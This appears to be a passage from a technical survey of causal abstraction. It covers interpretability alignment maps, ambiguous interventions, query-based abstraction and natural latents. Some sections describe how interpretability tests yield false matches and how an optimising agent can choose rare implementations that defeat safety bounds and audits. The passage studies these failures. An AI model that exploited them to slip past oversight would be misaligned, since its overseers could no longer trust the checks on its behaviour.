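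Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few technical conditions. They expected constructive abstraction to be the notion people would use most, and it has become common. Geiger and colleagues show that any constructive abstraction breaks down into three simple operations: leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging values of a variable.

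Averaging emissions fails Beckers and Halpern's original definition of constructive abstraction, although they list it as an example, and it fails for the same reason as the energies. If a regulator fixes one factory's emissions, the mean can still take any value because the other factory's emissions can vary. By the definition of ω_τ, the regulator's action therefore translates to doing nothing, although it does change the mean. Later versions avoid the problem by considering only interventions that set whole groups of variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) both define constructive abstraction this way. These versions guarantee nothing about interventions on only part of a group.

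Zaghw and colleagues also work out how much a constructive abstraction depends on the choice of low-level variables. Suppose that X1 and X2 are binary variables in separate groups, and we re-code them as Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and Y2 = X2. The re-coding loses no information, since X1 is 1 exactly when Y1 and Y2 differ. But do(X1 = 0) now sets Y1 equal to Y2 rather than to a constant. The models remain exact transformations of each other if the interventions are re-coded too, but X1 and X2 no longer correspond to separate groups of variables, because recovering X1 takes both Y1 and Y2.

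Their theorem identifies the safe re-codings, meaning those that preserve every constructive abstraction built on a given grouping of the variables. A safe re-coding can apply any reversible function to the values within each group and then move the variables around, as long as we keep track of which variables belong to which group. Any other re-coding destroys at least one of those abstractions. A safe re-coding must therefore keep the groups separate, but the function that computes a coarse variable from its group can be arbitrarily complicated.

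### Finding any algorithm in any network

That freedom has caused the most trouble in the study of neural networks. The low-level model is the network, with a variable for each neuron's activation, and the high-level model is an algorithm that the network may have learned. A trained network tends to spread one piece of information over many neurons and to use each neuron for several purposes, so separate groups of neurons rarely match the algorithm's variables. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called the alignment map, to a layer's activations and then divide the new coordinates into groups.

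Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example of what such a re-coding can do. One circuit has four binary inputs. It computes B1, which is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and B2, which is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, and outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. Another circuit also compares A1 with A2 and stores the answer in D1, but never uses it. It computes the final answer from the four inputs in a single step, stores it in D2 and copies D2 to the output. Defining B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, gives a reversible re-coding that turns the second circuit into the first.

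In the re-coded circuit, the missing structure comes from the intervention. Setting B1 to 1 requires setting D1 to 1 and also replacing the equation for D2 with one that compares only A3 and A4. The re-coded circuit never made that comparison separately, so the person intervening has to add it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this happens almost without limit. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

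- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that insert values the network or the algorithm reaches on some input, including values reached under other such interventions. Most researchers who study networks this way use only these interventions. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

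Under these assumptions, the alignment map can work as a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so a complicated enough function can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it and place the result in the coordinates reserved for that variable. When those coordinates are replaced with values from another input, the map's inverse can send the new combination to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. There is always room for these extra combinations, because the inputs are countable and the activations are real numbers. The table has to contain the right answer for every combination, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

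Such a map can exist even if nobody can find it, so they also tried to learn some. Their test swaps part of the re-coded activations between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect score doesn't prove that an abstraction holds, because the test checks only outputs.

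One experiment gave the two circuits' task, with vectors as inputs, to a small network that solved it more than 99% of the time. With linear alignment maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are no longer available there as separate variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that merely copies the first vector before computing the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps.

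The other experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, which had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA to pick the name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to master the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start of training. Because the untrained models have random weights, the fit must come from the map. These models also violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the theorem.

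Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks do this. But with arbitrary maps, every algorithm fits. They see no principled way to balance the complexity of the maps against their accuracy.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the problem is older than neural networks. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar arguments in 1988 and 1992 against naive accounts of when a physical system implements a computation. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted re-codings. They are willing to accept even the unrestricted class, because people can use the resulting map to control the system in the algorithm's terms. But they argue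 that some of these implementations explain nothing. A good explanation should let people predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the two-step algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

On this view, the theorem stands, but a map must also predict what the model does on new inputs. There is evidence that overfitted maps fail this test. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low because the lookup table had no entries for the new names. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task. Generalisation is a matter of degree, though, and depends on which new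 inputs one tries, so testing it can expose a bad map but can't prove that a map is good.

A simpler reply is to permit only linear maps. The Pythia results give this some support, because the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's ability did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument.

Even linear maps can produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. They imagine a language model in which one activation, n, decides whether the next verb is singular (negative n) or plural (positive n). Somebody adds a neuron g that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and connects it to nothing. The neuron can't affect the output. But suppose that a researcher re-codes the two activations as their sum, g + n, and their difference, g − n:

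| | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | singular |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | singular |
| "The man" with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | plural |

Swapping the sum turns a singular verb into a plural one, as if the model chose the verb's number from the subject's gender. The re-coding combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output. *Parasite Features* proves that such a false match exists for linear maps whenever a layer contains two such directions and the inputs are well enough separated along them. Under stricter assumptions, it exists even for pure rotations.

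The paper also finds a plausible case in a real model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Researchers had suggested that the model might store a variable for carrying the one. Rotations failed to locate it, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates succeeded. Swapping the supposed carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 could change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet accuracy was still 98.8% after deleting those two coordinates, compared with about 99.1% after deleting two random ones. The model evidently adds without them, unless it compensates for their loss. The same kind of map could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry would do.

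All of these false matches come from searching for a map that makes the two models agree. Thermometers give the temperature of a gas a meaning that doesn't depend on whether it predicts pressure, and the caretaker can count bulbs without consulting a causal model. A world model with learned variables lacks this protection. If training picks both the variables and the map that connects them to the physical system, a variable labelled "pressure" may follow the real pressure in the training data and something else elsewhere. A proof that the variable stays below a limit would then be valid, but it wouldn't show that the real pressure stays below that limit.

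## One high-level action, many ways to carry it out

A coarse variable can have a clear meaning even when it is unclear what intervening on it involves. Measuring total cholesterol with a blood test requires no causal model, but people can change the total only by changing the kinds of cholesterol it consists of, and they can do that in many ways. In an exact transformation, all the low-level interventions that carry out a given high-level intervention must have the same effect on the coarse variables.

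In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) call an intervention on a variable ambiguous when the chosen value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. In their example, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
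|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

The risk in the whole population is about 48%. Setting total cholesterol to medium lowers the risk to 10% if only HDL is high and raises it to 80% if only LDL is high. A researcher who only observes people with a medium total will find an average risk of 61%, which neither combination has. The average is closer to 80% because high LDL is the more common reason for a medium total.

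A researcher asked how a medium level of total cholesterol affects the heart could honestly give both figures, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or answer "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to give only one of the figures, and they point out that a randomised trial does this. Randomisation deals with confounding, but the experimenters still have to change the total with a particular drug or diet, and their data would not show that a different one could reverse the result.

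Spirtes and Scheines call their example hypothetical, but according to Rubenstein and colleagues, something like it happened. Researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease and ran experiments that assigned patients to diets meant to raise or lower it. Some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to diets that changed LDL and HDL differently. They cover this history in one paragraph, citing two books but not going through the individual trials, so it's better evidence that the problem can arise than that it explains those results. The argument holds as long as the two components have different effects, whether or not HDL is protective.

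### The effect depends on who chooses the diet

A formula with invented coefficients makes the dependence explicit. Suppose that

risk = 2·LDL − HDL.

Raising total cholesterol by 10 through LDL adds 20 to the risk, and raising it by 10 through HDL subtracts 10. If a share p of diets works through LDL and the rest work through HDL, the average effect is 20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10. Three clinics with different habits could then run flawless trials and disagree:

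| Share of diets that work through LDL | Average effect of raising the total by 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | +17 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −7 |

The effect can also fall outside the range from −10 to +20. A diet that raises LDL by 20 and lowers HDL by 10 also raises the total by 10, but it adds 50 to the risk. In general, raising LDL by 10 + c and lowering HDL by c adds 20 + 3c to the risk, and c is limited only by what a body can tolerate.

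Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, derive the general linear version. Let the aggregate be α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ, and let a unit of component Aⱼ add βⱼ to the outcome. If an intervention that raises the aggregate by one unit changes component j by dⱼ on average, its effect is

β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ, where α₁d₁ + … + αₖdₖ = 1.

For cholesterol, both α's are 1, the β's are 2 and −1, and the d's are p and 1 − p, which gives 3p − 1 per unit and 30p − 10 for ten units. The d's drop out only if βⱼ/αⱼ is the same for every component. Tsao and colleagues note that, for the effect of education on wages, equal ratios would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises wages as much as extra time in high school. They argue that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some distribution over its components, even if nobody states it.

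They mainly criticize a standard method in economics and epidemiology, which estimates effects using an "instrument", something that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. The estimate depends on the mixture of components that the instrument shifted. If an instrument raises LDL and HDL equally, the estimate for cholesterol is 0.5 per unit, which is correct only for p = 1/2. In one of the paper's simulations, the estimation formula gives 1.5 throughout, while the true effect falls from 4 to 0 as the implementation changes. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) warns that using an aggregate as the treatment can produce an average of the components' effects whose weights are not unique and may be negative. The diet that lowers HDL is an example, with a weight of 2 on LDL and −1 on HDL.

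Social variables have the same problem. A city can reduce traffic on a road by imposing a strict speed limit, which sends drivers onto other roads, or by adding public transport, which doesn't. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives this example and shows that even the direction of causation can depend on the available actions. In its toy model, X1 determines Y1, and Y2 determines X2. The average of the X's influences the average of the Y's for someone who can act only on X1 and Y1, and the reverse is true for someone who can act only on X2 and Y2.

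### Grouping states by their effects

One response is to allow only coarse variables that have the same effect however they are set. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) builds such variables from a detailed cause, such as the pixels of an image, and a detailed effect, such as the activity of many neurons. It puts two states of the cause in the same group if setting either one gives the same probabilities for every state of the effect. It puts two states of the effect in the same group if, for every state of the cause that could be set, the two are equally probable. The groups become the values of the coarse variables. Intervening on the coarse cause means setting the detailed cause to any state in the chosen group, since all of those states give the same probabilities for the effect.

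Under the invented formula, this procedure would discard total cholesterol and keep the weighted total 2·LDL − HDL. In Spirtes and Scheines's table, all four combinations have different risks, so no two can share a group and the procedure simplifies nothing. Exact groups are rare because they require many probabilities to be equal, so any real use of the method needs approximate ones.

Experimenting on every state of a detailed cause would be infeasible. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt therefore prove a "causal coarsening theorem", which allows states to be grouped first by observed probabilities instead of interventional ones. Confounding may split states with the same effect across several groups, but except in special cases it won't group states with different effects together. Experiments are then needed only to determine which groups to merge.

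Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, tried this approach on the equatorial Pacific. Winds there normally blow from the east and push surface water westwards, so that cold water rises off South America. During an El Niño this circulation weakens and the eastern Pacific warms, while during a La Niña the circulation strengthens and the water cools. The data were 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014, one of east-west wind and one of sea surface temperature, each a weekly average on a 9-by-55 grid. The algorithm has four steps:

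1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
2. Group the wind maps that lead to similar predictions.
3. For each temperature map, measure the distance to its near neighbours among the temperature maps that occurred with each group of winds. A short distance means that such a map is common with those winds.
4. Group the temperature maps that have similar sets of distances.

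The second step compares average temperatures only, so it can merge two wind maps that have the same average result but different spreads. Chalupka and colleagues accept this risk because estimating whole distributions over maps of this size is harder still. They asked for four groups of each kind, a number they call rather arbitrary, and gave the algorithm no information about when El Niños had occurred. They then named the groups by their appearance. Each row below gives the probabilities of the four temperature groups for one group of winds:

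| Wind, compared with the average | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Climatologists call it an El Niño when a certain region of the Pacific is more than 0.5°C warmer than normal. About 75% of the weeks in the El Niño group passed this threshold, and about 85% of those in the La Niña group passed the corresponding threshold for cold. With the 1.5°C threshold for strong events, the shares were about 25% and 50%. (The paper's text says over 50% for both, but its own figures contradict this for El Niño.) Ordinary clustering, which groups maps by appearance and ignores their relation to the wind, never did better, even with 16 clusters. When Chalupka and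 colleagues shuffled the weeks at random to break the link between wind and temperature, all four groups of winds gave nearly the same probabilities, as expected.

The result is impressive because the algorithm wasn't given a definition of El Niño, but these percentages only measure agreement with the climatologists' definition. An intervention on the wind is unambiguous only if all the wind maps in a group would have the same effect on the sea, and the percentages don't show that. The data are observational, sea temperatures also affect the winds, and the coarsening theorem doesn't cover feedback. Chalupka and colleagues suggest testing the groups by intervening on the wind in detailed climate models.

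### Shorter lists and stated probabilities

A modeller who wants to keep total cholesterol as a variable can restrict the allowed interventions instead, as Rubenstein and colleagues do for their exact transformations. If doctors prescribe only diets that split the change between LDL and HDL in the same proportion, raising the total by 10 has a single effect. The model then makes no predictions about any other diet.

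Restriction also either allows an implementation or excludes it. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, consider the many ways of raising the temperature of a gas. Giving one molecule an enormous velocity may be impossible, and a modeller can exclude it. But the remaining ways are not equally likely, especially if people can act on the gas only through a few air conditioners, and a list of allowed implementations doesn't include how likely each one is.

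A high-level action can often be carried out in many low-level ways, and a probability distribution can describe how likely each one is. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of setting a room to 70°F, which could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Nobody expects this, because heaters tend to have fans that spread the warmth. Their intervention distribution captures such knowledge with Pr(i | k), the probability that someone carries out the high-level intervention k by performing the low-level intervention i. Every implementation of k gets a positive probability, and everything else gets zero. Rischel and Weichwald's intervention kernel serves the same purpose by mapping each value of a coarse variable to a distribution over the values of the detailed variables grouped under it.

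This keeps the familiar variable and covers every implementation, but it can hide differences in their effects. Suppose that 32 out of 44 interventions that set total cholesterol to medium do so through high LDL, the same proportion as in Spirtes and Scheines's population. The average risk is then 61%. By Rischel and Weichwald's definition, a coarse model that predicts 61% has no error, although every patient faces a risk of either 10% or 80%. The measure that Beckers and colleagues propose would show an error, because it compares the prediction with each implementation before averaging.

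### When somebody new does the choosing

An intervention distribution depends on the people and machines that carry out an action as much as on the system they act on. Suppose an engineer estimates one from thousands of rooms with fan heaters and concludes that a room averaging 70°F is comfortable throughout. A new controller, built to save electricity, reaches the same average with the fan off, and the far corner stays cold. The physics of the room and the definition of its average temperature haven't changed, but the prediction fails because it relied on a fan circulating the air, as in the earlier rooms.

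The same thing can happen with the invented cholesterol formula. If 30% of past diets changed total cholesterol through LDL, the model predicts that raising the total by 10 lowers the risk by 1. But a food company that raises the total by 10 using LDL-raising ingredients, because they are cheaper, will raise the risk by 20. This can happen without any intent to harm if the company cares about something, such as cost, that happens to favor the harmful implementation.

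The old distribution gives less protection the further the new choices depart from it. If no implementation has become more than c times as likely as before, the probability of harm is at most c times its old value. This bound is useful when c is 2. But if an agent always picks an implementation that used to occur once in a thousand cases, c is 1,000, and the probability of harm can rise from 0.1% to 100%. Even a crude search can come close to this. Suppose an agent draws 1,000 implementations at random from past practice and keeps the one that best serves its goal. If the one-in-a-thousand implementation is the best for that goal, the agent will find and use it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

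The old frequencies give no protection against an adversary. Someone who wants to harm a patient while raising total cholesterol by 10 could raise LDL by 40 and lower HDL by 30, which adds 110 to the risk. The relevant quantity is now the worst result over all possible implementations, and any safety bound calculated from the old average no longer holds. Beckers and colleagues introduced their distribution because a worst-case measure counts rare cases, such as the superheated corner, that an abstraction is often meant to leave out. But a capable optimiser brings about those cases whenever they serve its goal.

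Checking that the frequencies have stayed the same isn't enough either. Both definitions assume that the choice of implementation is independent of the system's noise. Tsao and colleagues make a similar assumption, and call it a strong one. For example, suppose a heater warms either the left or the right side of a room, each half the time, and the only occupant sits on either side equally often. If the side heated is independent of where the occupant sits, the occupant is warm half the time. If a controller can see the occupant and always heats the other side, each side is still heated half the time, so an audit of the heater's settings would find nothing unusual, but the occupant is never warm.

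A restricted list of ways to carry out the action is more reliable when the chooser changes, provided that somebody enforces it. If a heater can't run without its fan, the cold corner is ruled out no matter who controls the heater. A list that merely records what people have done so far is no safer than a distribution. Grouping states by their effects also protects against a new chooser, if the groups are correct for unobserved states as well as for those in the data.

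That protection extends only to the effects used to form the groups. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines make heart disease depend only on total cholesterol, so a medium total carries a 30% risk however people reach it. Another disease depends only on HDL, with a risk of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high, so how people reach a medium total still determines which of those two risks they face.

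## Preserving only the questions that matter

In that second version of the cholesterol example, total cholesterol is a good variable for questions about heart disease alone but a bad one for questions about the other disease. The definitions so far can't express this, because they require two models to agree on the joint distribution of all the coarse variables under every allowed intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* instead defines agreement for one question, or query, at a time.

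A query Q is a probability in the detailed model, possibly under interventions. The state map τ turns it into a coarse query τ(Q) by replacing detailed values with coarse ones. The coarse model is Q-τ consistent with the detailed one if

value of Q in the detailed model = value of τ(Q) in the coarse model.

Some detailed questions have no coarse counterpart. In the paper's nutrition example, the coarse model replaces grams of carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P) with calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. This model can represent how often a dish has 20 calories, but not how often it contains 5 grams of carbohydrate and nothing else, because 5 grams of protein also has 20 calories. Different detailed questions can also have the same counterpart, such as questions about the two ways of raising total cholesterol.

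### Observations, interventions and counterfactuals

Queries come in three layers. Observational queries involve no intervention, and interventional queries involve one. Counterfactual queries compare what would happen under different interventions with the same noise, for example whether a patient who took a drug and stayed ill would have recovered without it.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* shows how two models can agree on the first layer and disagree on the second. In its example, a cancer drug is given in two doses, and half of the patients are rich. Rich patients have an 80% chance of taking the first dose, and those who take it have an 80% chance of taking the second. For poor patients, both probabilities are 20%. Rich patients who take both doses recover 90% of the time, and everybody else recovers 10% of the time.

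The coarse model keeps only whether a patient took both doses and whether the patient recovered. Of the 34% who take both doses, 94% are rich, so about 85.3% of them recover. If we fit the coarse model to these data and assume that treatment and recovery have no common cause, it gets every observational probability right. But if everybody had to take both doses, only half of those taking them would be rich, and the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%, not the 85.3% that the coarse model predicts.

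The paper gives an algorithm that builds a correct model over the same two variables by keeping the detailed noise, which affects both treatment and recovery, so the choice of variables doesn't cause the problem.

Agreement on interventions doesn't guarantee agreement on counterfactuals either. In the detailed model, the 10% of exceptions come from a noise term that reverses the outcome. A rich patient with reversed noise would recover without the full treatment but not with it, and such patients make up 5% of the total. Now imagine another coarse model with the same recovery rates for rich and poor patients, in which everyone who would recover without the treatment would also recover with it:

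| Query | Detailed model | Coarse model fitted to observations | Coarse model without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery among those who took both doses | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Recovery if everybody takes both doses | 50% | 85.3% | 50% |
| Patients who would recover only without the full treatment | 5% | 1.5% | 0% |

No trial on these variables could distinguish the detailed model from the last model, because no patient can both take the treatment and go without it. The difference would matter for a safety specification that forbids making anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

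*Neural Causal Abstractions* proves that a coarse model that matches the detailed one on a lower layer will almost never match it on a higher one. Even perfect training on observations is therefore not enough to predict interventions, so the modeller has to add causal assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables affect which. In the drug example, a modeller who knows that wealth affects both treatment and recovery can keep wealth in the model, average the 90% and the 10% over the whole population, and get 50% from the same data. Agreement on all three layers is equivalent to constructive abstraction, provided either model may be replaced with one that gives the same answers.

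### Changing a mechanism without fixing its value

The interventions in these queries all set variables to constants. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends abstraction to soft interventions, which can replace a variable's equation with any function of its original causes.

Coarsening can turn a hard intervention into a soft one, and vice versa. Take a circuit that adds two bits and stores the sum as a carry bit and a last bit. The coarse model has a single variable for the sum, Y3 = Y1 + Y2. Fixing the last bit at 1 is a hard intervention on the circuit, but the sum still varies with the inputs:

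| Inputs | Normal sum | Sum with the last bit fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 |

The new coarse equation is Y3 = 2·Y1·Y2 + 1, so the intervention on the sum is soft. For the opposite case, suppose a detailed model multiplies two integers and the coarse model records only whether each number is even. Doubling the second integer is a soft intervention in the detailed model, but it always makes that integer even, so it is a hard intervention in the coarse model.

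Soft interventions make it harder to derive the intervention map from the state map. Massidda and colleagues give an example in which two integers are never both odd and an intervention replaces a third variable's equation with the sum of the two. The coarse version of this intervention could make the third variable even exactly when both inputs have the same parity, or exactly when both are even. These rules differ only when both inputs are odd, which never happens, so both fit.

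To remove the ambiguity, Massidda and colleagues require the equations to agree for every combination of values, including those the model never reaches. The second translation then fails, since the sum of two odd numbers is even. The requirement also protects against a later change that makes both inputs odd. Under this stricter definition, each detailed intervention has a unique translation, which can be computed by choosing any detailed state that matches the coarse inputs, applying the changed equations, and coarsening the result. This computation uses the detailed equations, so the coarse model alone isn't enough to determine the translation.

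An agent's policy is closer to a soft intervention than to a hard one, because it makes the action depend on what the agent observes. The hard intervention do(A = a) fixes the action regardless of the observation. For example, a controller might always heat the side of the room away from the occupant. Suppose a coarse model records only which side is heated and whether the occupant is warm. It correctly gives the occupant a 1/2 chance of being warm under both do(left) and do(right), but it can't represent the controller's policy because it has no variable for the occupant's location.

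Adding the occupant's position solves the problem. In general, suppose that the agent observes o before choosing an action a, and that its policy picks a with probability π(a | o). The probability of an outcome y is then

P(y) = Σₒ Σₐ P(o) · π(a | o) · P(y | o, do(a)).

Every factor except the policy comes from queries about fixed actions. A coarse model therefore gives the right answer for every such policy if it has the right joint distribution of observation and outcome under each fixed action. The distribution of the outcome alone isn't enough, and the coarse observation must contain everything the policy uses. The definition by Massidda and colleagues has a similar limit, because a soft intervention can't add new causes. To cover all of an agent's possible policies, a modeller has to include everything the agent might observe among the causes of its action from the start.

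### Mapping questions up and down

Two recent papers restate abstraction in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. Lorenz and Tull treat a causal model as a wiring diagram. Each variable is a wire, and each mechanism is a box that turns the values of a variable's causes into probabilities for that variable. A query is a diagram built from the same boxes. A query about interventions on a variable omits the box that produces it and leaves its wire open as an input.

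An abstraction then consists of a pairing of coarse queries with detailed ones and a coarsening map for each coarse variable. For every pair, coarsening the inputs and running the coarse query must give the same result as running the detailed query and coarsening the outputs. Category theorists call such a set of maps a natural transformation. The commuting diagram is the same as for an exact transformation, except that the modeller chooses the queries for which it must commute.

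Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways of pairing queries. A downward abstraction assigns a detailed query to each coarse one, and an upward abstraction assigns a coarse query to detailed ones. In the election with 99 voters in three groups, the coarse query "set the first group's total and report the result" maps down to "set all 33 votes in the first group and report the result". Both queries leave the values unspecified. Once the values are specified, there are about 8.6 billion ways to set the 33 votes but only 34 possible totals, and many detailed queries can map up to the same coarse one.

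Exact transformations are upward abstractions, and so is query-relative consistency, restricted to the chosen queries. Constructive abstractions are downward ones. Filling in the values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one. Lorenz and Tull regard the downward kind as more fundamental because the meaning of "set the group's total" doesn't depend on which number it is set to. Someone with an answer from the coarse model also needs the downward map to find out which question about the detailed system it answers.

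### Matching mechanisms

A coarse model can answer a query correctly even if one of its mechanisms corresponds to no part of the detailed model. Lorenz and Tull therefore define a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each coarse mechanism matches a diagram of detailed ones. The mechanism and its diagram must give the same coarse result for every possible input.

A constructive abstraction provably has this property exactly when its groups of variables fit the detailed model's causal graph. We check a coarse variable by tracing the arrows backwards from its group and stopping at the groups of its coarse causes. In a deterministic model, the trace must not reach any other coarse variable's group. In a model with random mechanisms, the traces of two coarse variables must not overlap.

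Suppose, for example, that a selector switch lights the first of two bulbs when it is up and the second when it is down. The number of shining bulbs, N, is always 1, so a coarse model can omit the arrow from the switch to N and still give the right answer whether people set the switch, set both bulbs or do nothing. But tracing back from the bulbs leads to the switch, which isn't among N's coarse causes, so the mechanisms don't match. If the first bulb then burns out, N becomes 0 when the switch is up and 1 when it is down, which the coarse diagram can't express without the arrow. If the modeller had drawn the arrow at the start, even though N didn't depend on the switch then, the mechanisms would have matched, and only N's equation would have needed changing when the bulb burned out.

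When traces overlap, replacing a shared part can change several coarse mechanisms at once. Suppose a boiler heats two rooms, and the coarse model omits the boiler and makes each room's temperature depend directly on the thermostat setting. A new boiler changes both rooms' mechanisms, although the coarse diagram shows them as separate. If the traces don't overlap, a change to one detailed mechanism affects at most one coarse mechanism, and the modeller has to recheck only that one. Matched mechanisms are also easier to reuse, because each match holds for all inputs, so any new diagram built from them is automatically correct. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice have matching mechanisms.

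Sometimes a modeller has detailed models of only some parts of a system. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) maps several such models into different parts of one coarse model. In its example, one detailed model covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, while another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Together they cover a coarse model of predators, hunting, deer and squirrels, which neither covers alone. The paper also treats agreement on observations separately from agreement on interventions.

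*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) also requires coarse mechanisms to be compatible with those of the corresponding groups. According to Lorenz and Tull, this definition becomes mechanism-level abstraction after a necessary fix. The paper states that the definition is equivalent to agreement on all interventions on whole groups, but the selector switch without the arrow is a counterexample, because the two models agree on all those interventions and the coarse diagram still doesn't fit into the detailed one.

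Englberger and Dhami also give two reasons to merge values of a variable. If diet affects cholesterol and cholesterol affects the heart, a modeller can merge two cholesterol profiles when they have the same effect on the heart, or when their proportions within the merged group are the same under every diet. For example, if 73% of people with medium total cholesterol have high LDL whatever their diet, then the group's average risk is about 61% under every diet, even though the two profiles have very different risks. This second kind of merging preserves the answers to questions about diets but not to questions about a drug that lowers LDL directly.

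### Questions about distant things

All these definitions leave the choice of queries to the modeller. If the modeller can choose them after building the model, any model counts as an abstraction of any system, because one can pick just the questions that it happens to answer correctly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests a less arbitrary choice: a good abstraction keeps the information about a thing that bears on other things far away from it. Astronomers who predict a planet's orbit need the star's mass and position, but not the currents of gas inside it. In symbols, a summary f(X) is good enough if

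P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X.

"Far" means that many other variables lie between X and Y, and that their noise wipes out the details of X.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops this idea into theorems about when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if X1 and X2 are independent once its value is known (mediation) and either X1 or X2 alone is enough to determine it (redundancy). The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions for two chunks of the gas that are far apart. The temperature can be determined from either chunk, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

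The main theorem assumes that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. In the exact case, redundancy means Alice can compute her variable from X1 alone or from X2 alone, and the two results are always equal. Given Bob's variable, X1 and X2 are independent, so the two results are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's variable fixes the value of Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X1 or X2 as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice to be certain, her variable must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

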